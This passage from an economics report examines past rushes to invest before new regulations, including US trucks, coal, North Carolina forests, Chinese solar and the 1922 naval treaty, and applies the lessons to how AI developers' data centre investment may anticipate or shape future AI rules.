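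The study's dates complicate what looks like a clear case of retiming. The study treats July 2007 as the start of the standard, but in March of that year Smith and Lockridge (2007) reported in *2007 Truck Market* that the rush had already happened. Buyers had moved purchases from 2007 into 2006, when production soared, and dealers had stocked up on trucks with the old engines. If they are right, most of the study's "before" months came after the main rush, and the high sales in early 2007 may partly reflect dealers selling off that stock.

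The yearly controls make this worse. They give each year its own average level of sales, which means the model mostly compares early 2007 with late 2007. A strong first half then makes the second half look weak by a similar amount, so the close match between spike and slump is weaker evidence of retiming than it seems. The controls would also hide much of a rush that lasted throughout 2006, because it would raise that year's average.

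The monthly figures also depend on the length of the period. With five months on either side of July 2007, the spike halves to 2,248 trucks a month and the slump nearly doubles to 9,507. With six months, the spike is 7,376 and the slump is 4,005. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins think these differences are due to oil prices, which rose by 66% in 2007.

Other estimates of the rush are higher. Smith and Lockridge report that industry analysts put it at about 55,000 trucks. NADA, the American vehicle dealers' association, cites a figure of 104,077 from a survey by the consultancy NERA. The size of this rush, the best studied of its kind, is therefore uncertain by about a factor of three. Before the deadline, the trade magazine Work Truck reported a forecast that North American factories would build 358,000 heavy trucks in 2006 and 42% fewer in 2007. It also warned that manufacturers were already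 near full capacity, which might limit how many trucks companies could buy early.

In *Strategic Behaviors Toward Environmental Regulation*, Lam and Bausell (2007) studied the previous round of standards, which the EPA had moved up from 2004 to 2002, and found that truck production in the US and Canada rose by 20% to 23% in the six months before the deadline. They did not look for a slump afterwards, so their result doesn't show whether buyers bought trucks earlier or bought more of them. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins used sales instead of production and found no comparable spike around the 1998, 2002 or 2010 standards. They suggest that the 2007 standard was different because it cost the most and relied on technology unfamiliar to trucking companies.

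### Did the truck rush happen at all?

Three American environmental groups commissioned a study from the consultancy ERM, which compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks around the standards of 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2014. If all vehicle sales rise and fall together with the economy, any difference between the two groups near a deadline should be due to the standard. ERM found no effect on manufacturing jobs, and its results for production and sales generally didn't support the idea of a rush. It did find the expected pattern in Class 8 sales around 2007, but attributed it to other causes, including the tendency of heavy truck sales to fall ahead of a recession. NRDC's *Setting the Record Straight on Clean Truck Standards* adds that car sales slumped in a similar way even though cars had no new standard. (NRDC is one of the groups that paid for the study.)

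In Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says ‘No Evidence’ of Truck Prebuys* (2022), Kenny Vieth of ACT Research, a firm that forecasts truck sales, agrees with an interviewer that the group's claim is nonsense. He argues that sales clearly spiked before the 2004 and 2007 standards. By his account, there was no rush before the 2010 standard because the country was in a deep recession and companies that wanted to buy early couldn't borrow. He says there was none before the 2014 standard because the new trucks were better. They went about 7.5 miles on a gallon instead of 6.2, which saves 2,900 gallons a year for a truck that drives 100,000 miles, so they were easily worth paying an extra $6,000 for.

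Neither side sees a rush in 2010 or 2014. Both see something unusual in 2007 but disagree about the cause, and neither statistical method can fully settle this. ERM's comparison works only if truck and car sales would have moved in parallel without the standard. But if heavy truck sales fall ahead of recessions and car sales don't, as ERM's explanation of 2007 seems to require, then car sales are a poor guide to what truck sales would have been. Jobs are an even less precise measure, since a factory can meet a few months of extra demand with overtime.

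Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins have no comparison group, so their estimate of the rush includes anything else that specifically affected trucks in early 2007. Their margin of error is also too wide to distinguish a rush of fewer than about 1,800 trucks a month from chance, so they could easily have missed smaller rushes before the other standards.

There was very likely a rush in 2006, since the trade press described it as it happened and dealers deliberately stocked old-technology trucks. Its size is much less certain. It is plausible that buyers were mostly bringing forward purchases they would have made anyway, but this conclusion depends more on the model and the Swedish evidence than on the truck figures.

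### Coal before the Acid Rain Program

In 2008, the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn proposed the green paradox, in which fuel owners sell more before an expected climate policy begins, which lowers the price and leads consumers to burn more. Most of the theory that followed is about owners of a limited stock of fuel. An exception is a 2012 model by Smulders and colleagues, in which fuel isn't scarce and emissions rise because people build up energy-using equipment before the policy begins. Economists have since looked for similar behaviour outside energy, and Chen and colleagues mention a "steel paradox" in which people buy guns ahead of a ban.

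Di Maria and colleagues carried out the first empirical test. The Acid Rain Program became law in November 1990 and, from January 1995, limited sulphur dioxide emissions from 263 of the dirtiest generating units in the United States. Mine owners therefore had four years to sell coal under the old rules. They had the most reason to hurry with high-sulphur coal, which would be hardest to sell later. The theory therefore predicts that coal should have become cheaper, and that the affected power plants should have bought more coal, and dirtier coal.

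Coal prices did fall on the spot market, where plants buy for prompt delivery. They were about 9% lower in 1990 to 1992 than in the three years before. The discount for high-sulphur coal grew by about 40%. The price evidence has no comparison group, though. Prices had also fully recovered by 1994, the last year before the deadline, when sellers should have been most eager to sell. Di Maria and colleagues think a long miners' strike in 1993 may explain the recovery.

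For the other two predictions, they compared the affected plants with plants in the same states that the programme would not cover until 2000. The affected plants did not buy more coal overall, and the coal they bought on the spot market became cleaner. But affected plants that got more than 40% of their coal from the spot market increased their purchases by roughly 14% to 17% relative to the other affected plants.

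Most plants had little freedom to respond to the price. They bought coal under contracts that lasted about ten years on average, and state regulators required them to meet local demand for electricity, so they couldn't run more whenever coal was cheap. Where states required utilities to get compliance plans approved in advance, plants seem to have avoided risk by switching to cleaner coal early.

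### Cutting forests before the woodpeckers arrive

The red-cockaded woodpecker is an endangered bird that lives in old pine forests in the American South. Under the Endangered Species Act, landowners may not damage forest where the birds live, but they may cut down suitable forest before any birds arrive. Landowners have no announced deadline, because the restriction begins when a bird moves in, and nobody knows when that will be.

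Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether landowners cut early for this reason. They used government surveys of 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina in 1984 and 1990, and counted the woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot, because birds are more likely to arrive when more colonies are nearby. Under the guidelines of the time, a landowner had to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony, which could mean giving up $30,000 to $200,000 worth of timber.

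The chance that an owner would cut a stand of 50-year-old pines during those six years was 44.1% with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9% with 171 colonies nearby. Owners in areas with many birds also cut their trees about three years younger on average. Lueck and Michael think it more likely that a few owners cut decades early than that everyone cut slightly early.

The effects are modest, and the statistical evidence for them is not very strong. The results for colonies within 10 and 15 miles are significant at a fairly lenient threshold, but the result for five miles isn't, which is odd if the nearest birds are the most likely to move in.

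Even so, the damage may have been considerable. Lueck and Michael estimate that owners cut between 5,090 and 15,144 acres of suitable forest to avoid the rule, enough for 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions. In 1990 there were 371 active colonies in the Sandhills, the part of the state with the most birds, and the official goal for a viable population was 500. The birds prefer to nest in pines more than 70 years old, so replacing a lost stand takes most of a human lifetime. For the timber business this is only retiming, because the owner sells the same trees somewhat sooner. For the woodpeckers the loss is close to permanent. (The Act also stopped landowners who already had birds from cutting, and Lueck and Michael could not work out whether it did more harm or good overall.)

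Landowners lost little by cutting early. An owner interested only in timber would cut southern pine after 30 to 35 years anyway, so those who cut early mostly gave up hunting and scenery, and some earned more from their timber.

Lueck and Michael cite a 1999 newspaper report that landowners in North Carolina drained 15 to 20 times as much wetland in a few months as they would in a normal year, after the state proposed stricter drainage rules. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) estimates that landowners developed land about a year sooner because the government had mapped it as habitat for another species.

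### China's solar boom of 2025

The largest recent rush was in China. In February 2025 the government announced that new solar and wind projects would lose their guaranteed price for electricity. The change had two deadlines, according to OPIS's *China's June Solar Installations Hit YTD Low on Policy Rollout* (2025). Rooftop and other small projects had to connect to the grid by the end of April to keep the right to sell all their power to it. From 1 June, new projects in general had to sell their electricity on the market.

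Developers in China installed 45 gigawatts (GW) of solar in April 2025, 93 GW in May and 14 GW in June, compared with 19 GW in May 2024 (Patel, 2026). In May 2025 alone, China added more solar capacity than the US had in the previous two years (Trivium China, 2025).

Very few developers could have planned, financed and built a large solar farm between February and May, so many of these projects were probably already under way, and developers hurried to finish and connect them. They also had no trouble finding panels. Production figures in TaiyangNews' *CPIA* (2026) imply that Chinese factories made about 310 GW of panels in the first half of 2025, far more than developers installed in China.

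Enough time has passed to apply the spike-and-slump test. Bernreuter Research's *Solar demand in China slightly recovers after slump in spring* (2026) recommends comparing installations with those before the rush, because 2025 was so abnormal. The table uses 2024 as the baseline. The later figures come from OPIS's *China’s October Solar Installation Slowdown Raises Inventory Pressures* (2025) and from two reprinted trade reports, *Chinas Photovoltaik-Zubau sinkt in den ersten drei Quartalen 2026 um 54 Prozent* (2026) and *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026).

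| Period | Installed (GW) | Same months of 2024 (GW) | Difference | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–May 2025 | 198 | 79 | +119 | +119 |
| June–December 2025 | 117 | 198 | −81 | +38 |
| January–June 2026 | 72 | 102 | −30 | +8 |
| July–October 2026 | 52 | 79 | −27 | −19 |

At the end of 2025, the rush appeared to have added a good deal of investment. The slump had offset only about two-thirds of the spike, and the year's total was a record 315 GW. By October 2026, the slump was larger than the spike. Stopping the count after seven months, as in the truck study, would have led to the wrong conclusion.

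The slump probably reflects both the gap left by projects that were brought forward and lasting deterrence, because the new prices have so far been far lower than the old guaranteed ones. But some developers may only be waiting. David Fishman, an energy consultant whom Patel quotes, says that developers and banks are still working out how to finance projects without guaranteed revenue. If developers are waiting, some of the missing projects will appear later, and the running total will rise again. In July 2026 Bernreuter Research forecast 220 GW for the full year, but reaching that would now take about 96 GW in November and December, compared with 62 GW in the same months of 2025.

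The sizes of the spike and the slump also depend on the baseline. If installations would have kept growing after 2024 without the change, the spike was smaller than the table shows and the slump larger. The reverse is true if China's grid was running out of room for more solar.

### Why some rushes were larger than others

| Case | Notice | What people had to do in time | How long the effect lasts | Protection for those who acted early | Size of the rush |
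|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trucks, 2007 | About 6 years | Buy a truck with an old engine | Life of the truck | Full | About 2 months of normal sales, perhaps much more |
| Swedish cars, 2018 | 7 months | Register a car | Life of the car | Full | 22–25% |
| US coal, 1995 | About 4 years | Sell and burn more coal | Coal is used up at once | None after the start date | None overall, 14–17% at plants free to buy |
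| North Carolina forests | No fixed date | Cut the trees | Decades | Full, unless birds arrive | Chance of cutting up 7 points |
| Chinese solar, 2025 | About 4 months | Connect to the grid | Decades | Old pricing terms | 2.5 times the previous year's installations |

More notice did not produce a larger rush. Truck buyers had about six years, but early buying seems to have begun only near the deadline. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins explain that a truck bought well before the deadline spends more of its life earning ordinary freight rates and less earning the higher rates that come later, so buyers do better to wait until the last moment. Longer notice mainly helps people who need time to prepare. With four months, Chinese developers could finish solar farms already under way but could hardly start large ones.

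The size of the gain from acting before the rule seems to matter a great deal. The truck standard added less than 10% to the price of a typical large truck, whereas the Chinese reform affected a solar farm's earnings for the rest of its life. The exemption also has to last. A trucking company could keep its old engine for as long as the truck ran, but a power plant that burned extra coal in 1993 still had to meet the limit in 1995.

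People also have to be able to act before the rules change. Long contracts stopped most power plants from buying more coal, and a credit shortage stopped trucking companies from rushing in 2010. The Chinese rush, by far the largest of the five, combined a large gain from acting early with plenty of spare panels. With so few cases, and such different ones, this pattern is plausible but not established.

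### Which of these features frontier AI shares

Like a solar farm, an AI data centre lasts for decades and depends on a grid connection, and a permanent exemption could be worth a lot over its life. If a rule exempted sites that were running by a certain date, developers would probably race to finish the ones they had already started, as solar developers did in China. Starting new ones in time would be much harder.

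The truck model assumes that manufacturers can deliver any number of trucks at the usual price. Chinese solar panel makers could supply panels almost that freely, but NVIDIA's chips are already sold out. AI developers are therefore more like truck buyers in 2006, whose suppliers were near full capacity.

The 2014 trucks are the best comparison for chips, which also improve quickly. The new trucks were so much cheaper to run that hardly anyone wanted to stock up on the old model. For the same reason, a rule that made next year's chips slightly more expensive to use would probably have little effect on purchases. A rule that cut off access to those chips entirely could have a larger effect, so stockpiling before export controls should be treated separately.

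Rules about how developers train or use their models may exempt nobody, as with the Acid Rain Program. A developer then gains little by hurrying, unless it takes an action that it can't undo. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, it can't take them back, whatever the law later requires. Like an early clear-cut, an early release may change only the timing for the company, but its effect on everyone else is permanent.

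AI investment is also growing so fast that the spike-and-slump test may not work on it. NVIDIA's finance chief has forecast that the five biggest cloud companies will spend about $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. If an expected rule led them to move a tenth of the 2027 spending into 2026, they would spend $930 billion in 2026 and $1.17 trillion in 2027, which is still an increase of 26%. Spending would grow more slowly instead of slumping, and to recognise the retiming, researchers would need to know how fast spending would have grown without the rule.

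## Investing early to influence the rule itself

A developer that files for its permit before the deadline avoids the new rule without changing it for anyone else. Early investment may also affect the rule's content, or whether the government adopts one. If a lot of new capacity is already running when the government decides, strict limits may cost too much to impose. But a burst of building may also persuade the government to act.

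A firm that hopes to weaken the rule doesn't need an exemption, because a milder rule helps it no matter when it invests. But a milder rule also helps rivals that waited, so the firm pays the full cost of investing early and gets only part of the benefit.

### Why a finished building is harder to forbid

Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build, will earn 120 over its life after running costs, and will do 60 worth of harm to its neighbours. Building it would leave society 40 worse off (120 − 100 − 60), so the government should refuse permission before construction begins. Once the data centre is built, nobody can get the 100 back. Closing it would prevent 60 of harm but give up 120 of earnings, so the government now does better to leave it open. A developer that foresees this will build despite the government's threats and make a profit of 20.

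Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, describe the same problem on a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody lived. If people were sure the government would never build dams there, they would stay away. But they know that once there are enough houses, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do. So people build the houses, and then the army's engineers build the dams. Economists call this a commitment problem, because people don't believe a threat that the government will later have good reason to drop.

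In simplified notation, a government that could fix its future rule at the outset should tighten it until:

D + E × V = 0

D is the direct effect on society of making the rule slightly stricter, taking existing investments as given. E is how much today's investment changes when firms expect the stricter rule, and V is what each unit of that investment is worth to society. For a harmful project, E and V are both negative, so their product is a gain. But by the time the government applies the rule, firms have already invested. It can no longer change their decisions, so it ignores E × V and tightens the rule only until D = 0.

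The officials in this account choose the best policy for the situation they are in, and they are neither corrupt nor short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott argue that society would do better if a fixed rule, such as a law against building on the flood plain, took that choice away from them. A permit requirement does something similar for data centres, since it makes the government decide before the developer has sunk its money.

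Politics usually makes closure harder still. The employees and customers of a working site, and the town that taxes it, all know what they would lose, whereas nobody works at a proposed site yet. Scale also matters, because the government would not build a dam for one house. A small developer can't expect its data centre to change national policy, but a very large developer might.

However, sunk investment can leave a firm exposed. Kydland and Prescott's other example is patents. Once a useful invention exists, society would gain by refusing the patent and letting everyone copy it, but nobody would then invest in the next invention. Similarly, the government in the data centre example could leave the site open and charge the developer 60 for the harm. The developer would keep running it, because it would still earn 60 rather than nothing, but would lose 40 on the whole project. Sunk investment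 therefore protects a firm much better against closure than against expensive conditions.

Resale could weaken even the protection against closure. Epoch AI's estimate implies that computing hardware makes up about 68% of the cost. If a closed site could sell that hardware at full price, closure would recover 68 of the 100, slightly more than the 60 that society gains by letting the site run. Closure would make sense only if the hardware kept at least about 88% of its price, which seems unlikely for chips that lose their value within several years. The buyer would also run the chips elsewhere, so closure might move some of the harm instead of preventing it.

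### Arriving at negotiations in a dirtier state

Many rules are negotiated rather than simply announced by a government. *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole, 2010) studies what happens when countries put off a climate agreement and everyone knows they will negotiate later.

In their model, two regions first choose their own policies, such as how much to invest in clean technology. In the second period they negotiate pollution limits and payments to each other. A region that has invested little in clean technology would pollute heavily if the talks failed, and three effects follow from this:

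- *Brinkmanship.* Heavy pollution would hurt the other region, so the other region will concede more to avoid failure. This effect is strongest for a region with a lot of bargaining power.
- *Effort substitution.* A region with little bargaining power cares mostly about how it would fare without a deal. It would pollute more in that case, so it has less use for clean equipment and buys less of it in advance.
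- *Raising the rival's cost.* If each extra ton of pollution does more harm than the last, a region that commits itself to polluting more gives the other a stronger reason to cut.

A small example shows how much delay can matter. Two identical regions start with only dirty equipment. Cleaning a share x of that equipment in one period costs x²/2, and each unit still dirty at the end costs each region 0.2. If the regions negotiate, they split the gains equally.

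| When the regions agree | Cleaned in period 1 | Cleaned in period 2 | Still dirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| In period 2 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Never | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Cleaning one more unit early is worth 0.4 to the two regions together. But it also makes failed talks less harmful to the neighbour, which can then hold out for better terms, so the region that did the cleaning keeps only 0.2 of that 0.4. Without brinkmanship it would keep 0.3 and clean 30% in the first period. The late agreement still helps here, but Beccherle and Tirole show that in some other cases a delayed negotiation leads to more pollution than no negotiation.

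Beccherle and Tirole apply the model to governments that issue permits for future pollution before a treaty exists. A government could buy the permits back later, but companies that already hold them are in a stronger position to resist, so issuing them weakens its own future limits. They recommend that countries unable to agree on a full treaty at least limit how many such permits they issue and how many companies can save for later.

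The model fits talks between countries better than a dispute between a company and its regulator, because a regulator can impose a rule without the company's consent and rarely pays the company to accept it. The closest AI equivalent would be two governments that expect to negotiate limits on computing capacity and build as much of it as they can before the talks.

### The battleship Mutsu

Something like this happened at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, where the United States, Britain and Japan negotiated an end to their race to build battleships. On the first day, 12 November, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that they scrap all their ships under construction and build no more for ten years. Each could keep one recently completed ship. His list of ships to scrap included Japan's Mutsu, which had entered service less than three weeks earlier.

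Whether the Mutsu counted as finished therefore became a major issue. The Australian Press Association's *The Japanese Navy* reported that Japanese newspapers objected to Hughes's description of the ship as merely launched. The newspapers argued that the navy had already commissioned it, putting it in the same position as the California, an American ship Hughes planned to keep. Japan also wanted a larger share of the total. The U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, a telegram from that November, quotes Japan's chief delegate, Kato Tomosaburo, asking for slightly more than 60% of the other countries' tonnage.

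Japan kept the Mutsu, but the United States and Britain demanded compensation. At meetings in December, Hughes warned that if Japan kept the ship, the other two "would have to build" too, according to Navy General Board, a naval history website. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), a critical American article, lists the resulting trades. Japan kept the 33,800-ton Mutsu and scrapped an older 20,800-ton ship. The United States completed two 32,600-ton ships in place of two older 20,000-ton ones. Britain could build two new ships of up to 35,000 tons each and had to scrap four old ones.

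By these figures, Japan gained 13,000 tons and the United States 25,200, so the ratio between their fleets hardly changed. Britain gave up tonnage but got newer ships. In *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, his official report as New Zealand's delegate, Salmond (1922) expected the two new ships and the Hood to be the three most powerful warships in the world. Japan kept the Mutsu by finishing it in time, but gained little or no advantage over its rivals.

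Having already spent money on a ship didn't reliably save it. Hughes chose which American ship to complete partly by asking where the navy had spent the most, but Salmond reports that the United States also agreed to destroy fifteen unfinished battleships and battlecruisers on which it had already spent $332 million. A government that wants an agreement badly enough can accept such losses, especially when its rivals accept them too.

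The motives are harder to establish than the trades. Japan began building the Mutsu in 1918, more than three years before the conference, so it can't have started the ship to influence this treaty. The diplomatic papers show that the delegates insisted on keeping it. The public also had a stake in the ship because donations had paid for part of it. The American critic alleged that the whole argument about ratios was a distraction from Japan's real aim, which was to stop the United States from fortifying its Pacific islands. The treaty did freeze those fortifications, but he inferred the plan from how the Japanese delegates behaved.

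The evidence of a deliberate bargaining move is stronger for Britain. According to Navy General Board, historians agree that Britain formalised its orders for four giant ships a few weeks before the conference purely to have something to trade, and that the Treasury did not intend to pay for them. The negotiators then counted all four among the ships Britain was giving up. Britain's delegate, Arthur Balfour, tried to keep two of them but had to settle for the smaller pair. So even investment that exists mostly on paper can be useful in a negotiation if the other side is willing to count it.

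### Eleven coal plants in Texas

In 2006, the Texas power company TXU announced that it would build eleven coal-fired generating units for about $10 billion. Many people expected Congress to limit carbon dioxide emissions within a few years. Critics alleged that TXU was hurrying to get its plants approved before then, hoping Congress would exempt them or give them free emission permits. TXU said it was building them because Texas needed more electricity and coal was cheaper than natural gas.

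The allegation is plausible, but the timing of the plan doesn't prove it, because expensive gas gave the company an ordinary commercial reason to build. Free permits for existing plants would also have left the national limit unchanged, so critics were mostly describing an attempt to escape a future rule rather than change it. Eleven new plants could also have weakened the limit by making compliance more expensive for Texas. Beccherle and Tirole mention large investments in coal plants as an example of a choice that makes later pollution cuts harder. Telling the two motives apart would require knowing what TXU's managers said to each other about future climate law.

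In early 2007, the private equity firms buying TXU agreed to drop eight of the eleven units, which helped win some environmental groups' support for the takeover. This cost the buyers little because most of the money was still unspent. Like Britain's four ships, the cancelled units had value as a concession, whether or not anyone had planned them for that purpose.

### Holding back to avoid a rule

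A firm can also influence a rule by restraining itself. *Pricing by the Firm Under Regulatory Threat* (Glazer and McMillan, 1992) models a monopolist that fears regulation and charges less than it otherwise would, so that legislators have less to gain by regulating it. *Self-Regulation Under Asymmetric Cost Information* (Saglam, 2018) describes this mechanism and extends it to a firm whose costs legislators don't know.

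Any of N legislators can propose a bill to regulate the firm. Drafting and promoting the bill costs a legislator K, and regulation is worth B to each of them, whoever proposes it. Everyone would therefore like somebody else to do the work. In equilibrium, the chance that at least one legislator proposes the bill is:

1 − (K/B)^(N/(N−1))

With two legislators, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, the chance of regulation is 75%. If the firm cuts its price enough to reduce the benefit to 1.25, the chance falls to 36%. The firm gives up some profit every year to improve its chance of staying unregulated. In Saglam's simulations, inefficient firms cut their prices the most, and some charge less than the regulator would have required.

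US credit card companies may have cut interest rates in the 1990s to influence threatened regulation. Rates fell after the threat, and the large, politically visible companies cut theirs by more than small ones did. But rates could plausibly have fallen in those years for other reasons, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Both versions of the model are about prices, so applying them to investment takes an extra assumption. Low prices please voters directly, but voters mostly don't notice when a company decides not to build a data centre. The model would best fit an AI developer whose investment visibly annoyed the public, for example by raising electricity bills. The developer might then build less, build somewhere else, or pay for its own power supply. Paying for its own power would reduce opposition without reducing investment.

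### When expectations of a rule make it more likely

A monopolist knows that its own behaviour affects the chance of regulation, but in an industry with many firms, each may be too small to affect it. In Albuquerque and colleagues' financing model, firms invest early because lenders will charge more after a rule. They add a regulator that is more likely to act the more the whole industry invests early in polluting projects.

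Each firm treats the chance of the rule as fixed, because its own spending barely changes total investment. But if all firms expect the rule, they all invest early and together make it more likely. In equilibrium, the chance firms expect equals the chance their investment produces. Albuquerque and colleagues write this as λ* = Λ(m × I₀(λ*)), where λ* is the equilibrium chance of the rule, m is the number of firms, I₀ is what each one invests early, and Λ is the regulator's response.

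More than one probability of a rule can satisfy this condition. Suppose firms invest nothing early if they think the probability is 30% or less, and 2 units for each percentage point above 30, up to a maximum of 75 units. The probability that the regulator acts is 20%, plus 0.8 percentage points for each unit of early investment.

| Chance of a rule that firms expect | Early investment | Resulting chance of a rule |
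|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 20% |
| 40% | 20 | 36% |
| 60% | 60 | 68% |
| 80% | 75 | 80% |

The expectations in the first and last rows are self-fulfilling. If firms expect a 40% chance, they invest too little to make the actual chance that high, and expectations drift down towards 20%. If they expect 60%, they invest enough to raise the chance to 68%, and expectations climb towards 80%. The tipping point is about 47%, so a speech or a leaked draft that moved expectations from 45% to 50% could push the industry from the calm outcome to the rushed one, even if nothing else changed.

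A threat meant to discourage investment can then increase it, and a signal that rules are less likely can reduce it. Albuquerque and colleagues suggest that this might explain why firms seem to have reacted to the Paris Accord but not to other UN climate conferences. It might, but a model that allows either outcome can fit almost any pattern after the fact. Testing the explanation would require measuring what firms expected before each conference, and whether regulators then responded to what the firms had built.

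The result also depends on the kind of investment. Albuquerque and colleagues contrast their model with one by Biais and Landier, in which firms invest in clean technology. This makes emission caps less of a burden, so the regulator is more willing to impose them, and strict rules go together with high green investment. AI developers could have the same effect by investing in reliable safety tests, because a government can more easily require a test that already exists.

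If early investment makes the rule less likely, as on the flood plain, there is only one possible outcome instead of two. Firms that expected a rule would build, but building would make the rule less likely and so weaken their reason to build. Expectations would then settle at a single level in between. Whether frontier AI has one possible outcome or two therefore depends largely on whether more capacity makes regulation more or less likely.

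### Does building more protect AI developers?

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that data centres have attracted rules. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, counts more than 200 bills in 2025 on data centres' locations, energy use, tax breaks and environmental standards, of which more than 40 became law. Several states have passed laws to protect other customers from higher electricity costs, and a committee in Congress has approved a similar protection. Some states and towns have halted new sites.

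The build-out plausibly caused many of these measures, since few people would worry about data centres' electricity use if there were hardly any data centres. The link is less clear for rules on AI models. People may want those because of job losses, chatbots or fears about the technology, and might still want them if developers had built half as much.

Public opinion gives politicians a reason to act in either case. McGuireWoods cites polls in which 70% of Americans oppose AI data centres in their communities. *For AI, the Worm Has Turned* (2026), a newsletter from the venture capital firm Tusk Ventures, cites other polls that put opposition at nearly half, so the exact level is uncertain. The newsletter also cites a March 2026 University of Pennsylvania survey in which 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact and 42% a negative one. Wide use doesn't seem to have made AI popular,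 although people can dislike a product and still object when the government takes it away.

The industry has also tried to influence the rules with money. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, to support candidates who favour light regulation. Tusk Ventures doubts that donations and attack ads will be nearly enough. It points out that both Republican and Democratic states are passing new laws, and thinks that today's rules are probably the most permissive AI companies will ever face. If many investors agree, they have a reason to invest sooner.

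Governments also depend on the developers to some extent. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. An agency that uses a model every day would lose access to it if a rule took it off the market. But the agency also has more reason to want control over that model, and a large customer can insist on conditions that a regulator would struggle to get passed into law. The contracts are small compared with the developers' spending, so they are weak evidence of how hard it would be for the government to do without any one company.

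The US government's brief restriction of Fable 5 in June 2026 is weak evidence either that developers are easy to restrain or that they are hard to restrain for long. The model was so new that few customers could have come to depend on it, and a fix for the security flaw would explain the reversal just as well as pressure from users.

The federal order on early government access, from the same month, may be more informative. Tusk Ventures sees it as a sign that public hostility had become too strong for President Trump to ignore, but also calls the voluntary scheme "very industry-friendly". If that reading is right, the industry's growth made a rule more likely and also helped keep it mild. A model that includes only the probability of regulation can't represent both effects, and firms would respond differently to a likely but mild rule than to an unlikely but harsh one.

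Pennsylvania now requires data centre developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure and get local consent before the state will grant a permit. Conditions like these mainly affect sites that still need permits, so developers with large sites already running have helped to provoke a rule that falls mostly on whoever builds next. We would expect this if governments find it easier to refuse new projects than to close existing ones. Such rules could increase concentration across firms even if nobody planned it, although the largest developers also want to build many more sites, which will face the same conditions.

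Some companies may deliberately invest early to influence the rule. Tusk Ventures advises AI companies to propose regulations that their own product meets, and ideally only their own, so that the rule keeps competitors out. A company following this advice would invest early in meeting the standard it wanted the government to adopt, and would then welcome a strict rule.

The government can impose rules on how developers train and release models without closing any data centres. A data centre that can't train the next frontier model can still run existing ones or rent its chips to other customers. Its owner may earn much less than it had hoped, but most of the equipment stays in use. Sunk investment in computing capacity therefore protects developers from such rules less than a coal plant protects a power company. Developers probably get more protection from having customers who rely on a particular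 model than from their computing capacity.

A developer worried about stricter rules could also build more slowly to calm the public. If it accounts for a fifth of the industry's investment and cuts its own by half, the total falls by only 10%, and less if rivals take over the land and chips it gives up. It alone bears the losses from holding back, while every developer benefits if its restraint prevents a stricter rule.

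## Competition between developers facing the same deadline

A developer that waits to build risks permanently losing customers to a rival that builds first. This risk makes waiting less valuable and leads developers to try to preempt one another. A rule that would barely speed up a monopolist's investment could therefore start a rush among competitors.

### Why rivals rush, and why they sometimes wait together

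*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies firms that choose when to adopt a new technology. Suppose two firms would each earn more by adopting first in June than by adopting second. One would then plan to adopt in May, the other would respond with a plan for April, and so on until the first adopter has to move so early that it gains no more than the second. The threat of being preempted therefore leaves two firms with equal gains, but this result does not hold for larger groups.

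Fudenberg and Tirole find that the firms can also both adopt late if the gain from going first is small enough, and that this is better for each firm.

Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, added uncertainty. Two firms can each start a research project to win the same patent. The patent's value fluctuates, discovery takes an unpredictable time, and only the firm that gets there first earns anything. A single firm with no competitor would start its project once the patent's value reached:

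β/(β − 1) × (r + h − μ)/h × K

Here K is the cost of the project, h is the rate of discovery, r is the interest rate and μ is the expected growth in the patent's value. The number β is always above 1. Greater volatility in the patent's value moves β closer to 1 and makes the firm wait longer. Suppose a project costs 100, the discovery rate is 20% a year, the interest rate is 4%, and the patent's value has no expected growth and a volatility of 20%. The project breaks even when the patent is worth 120, but β is 2, so the firm waits until the patent is worth 240. If the first firm to invest could shut out its rival completely, each would try to invest just before the other, and one of them would invest at 120, which would eliminate the value of waiting.

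In Weeds's model, a firm that starts second can still make the discovery first, so waiting keeps some of its value. A firm that starts also gives its rival a reason to follow quickly. Both firms may foresee this and hold off for fear of starting a race, and they then wait even longer than a single firm would. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until somebody tries to break away. Whether the firms rush or wait together depends on the model's parameters. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* uses another two-firm model and finds that firms always adopt together if demand is volatile enough.

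These models don't include a deadline. Adding one would probably make it harder for developers to keep to a shared, slower pace, because each would know that the others have to speed up by a certain date if they want the exemption.

### Two developers and one exemption

In the earlier example, a firm gained 25 by waiting a year and 10 by building now. Suppose two developers each have a project like this and their own customers. If only one builds now, it also takes some of the other's customers, so it gains 20 and the other gains 5. The table shows what one developer gains.

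| | Rival waits | Rival builds now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 25 | 5 |
| Build now | 20 | 10 |

Each developer does best by doing the same as the other. If both wait, each gets 25, while a developer that built alone would get 20. If both build, each gets 10, while a developer that waited alone would get 5. Both outcomes are therefore stable, even though each developer gets 15 more when both wait.

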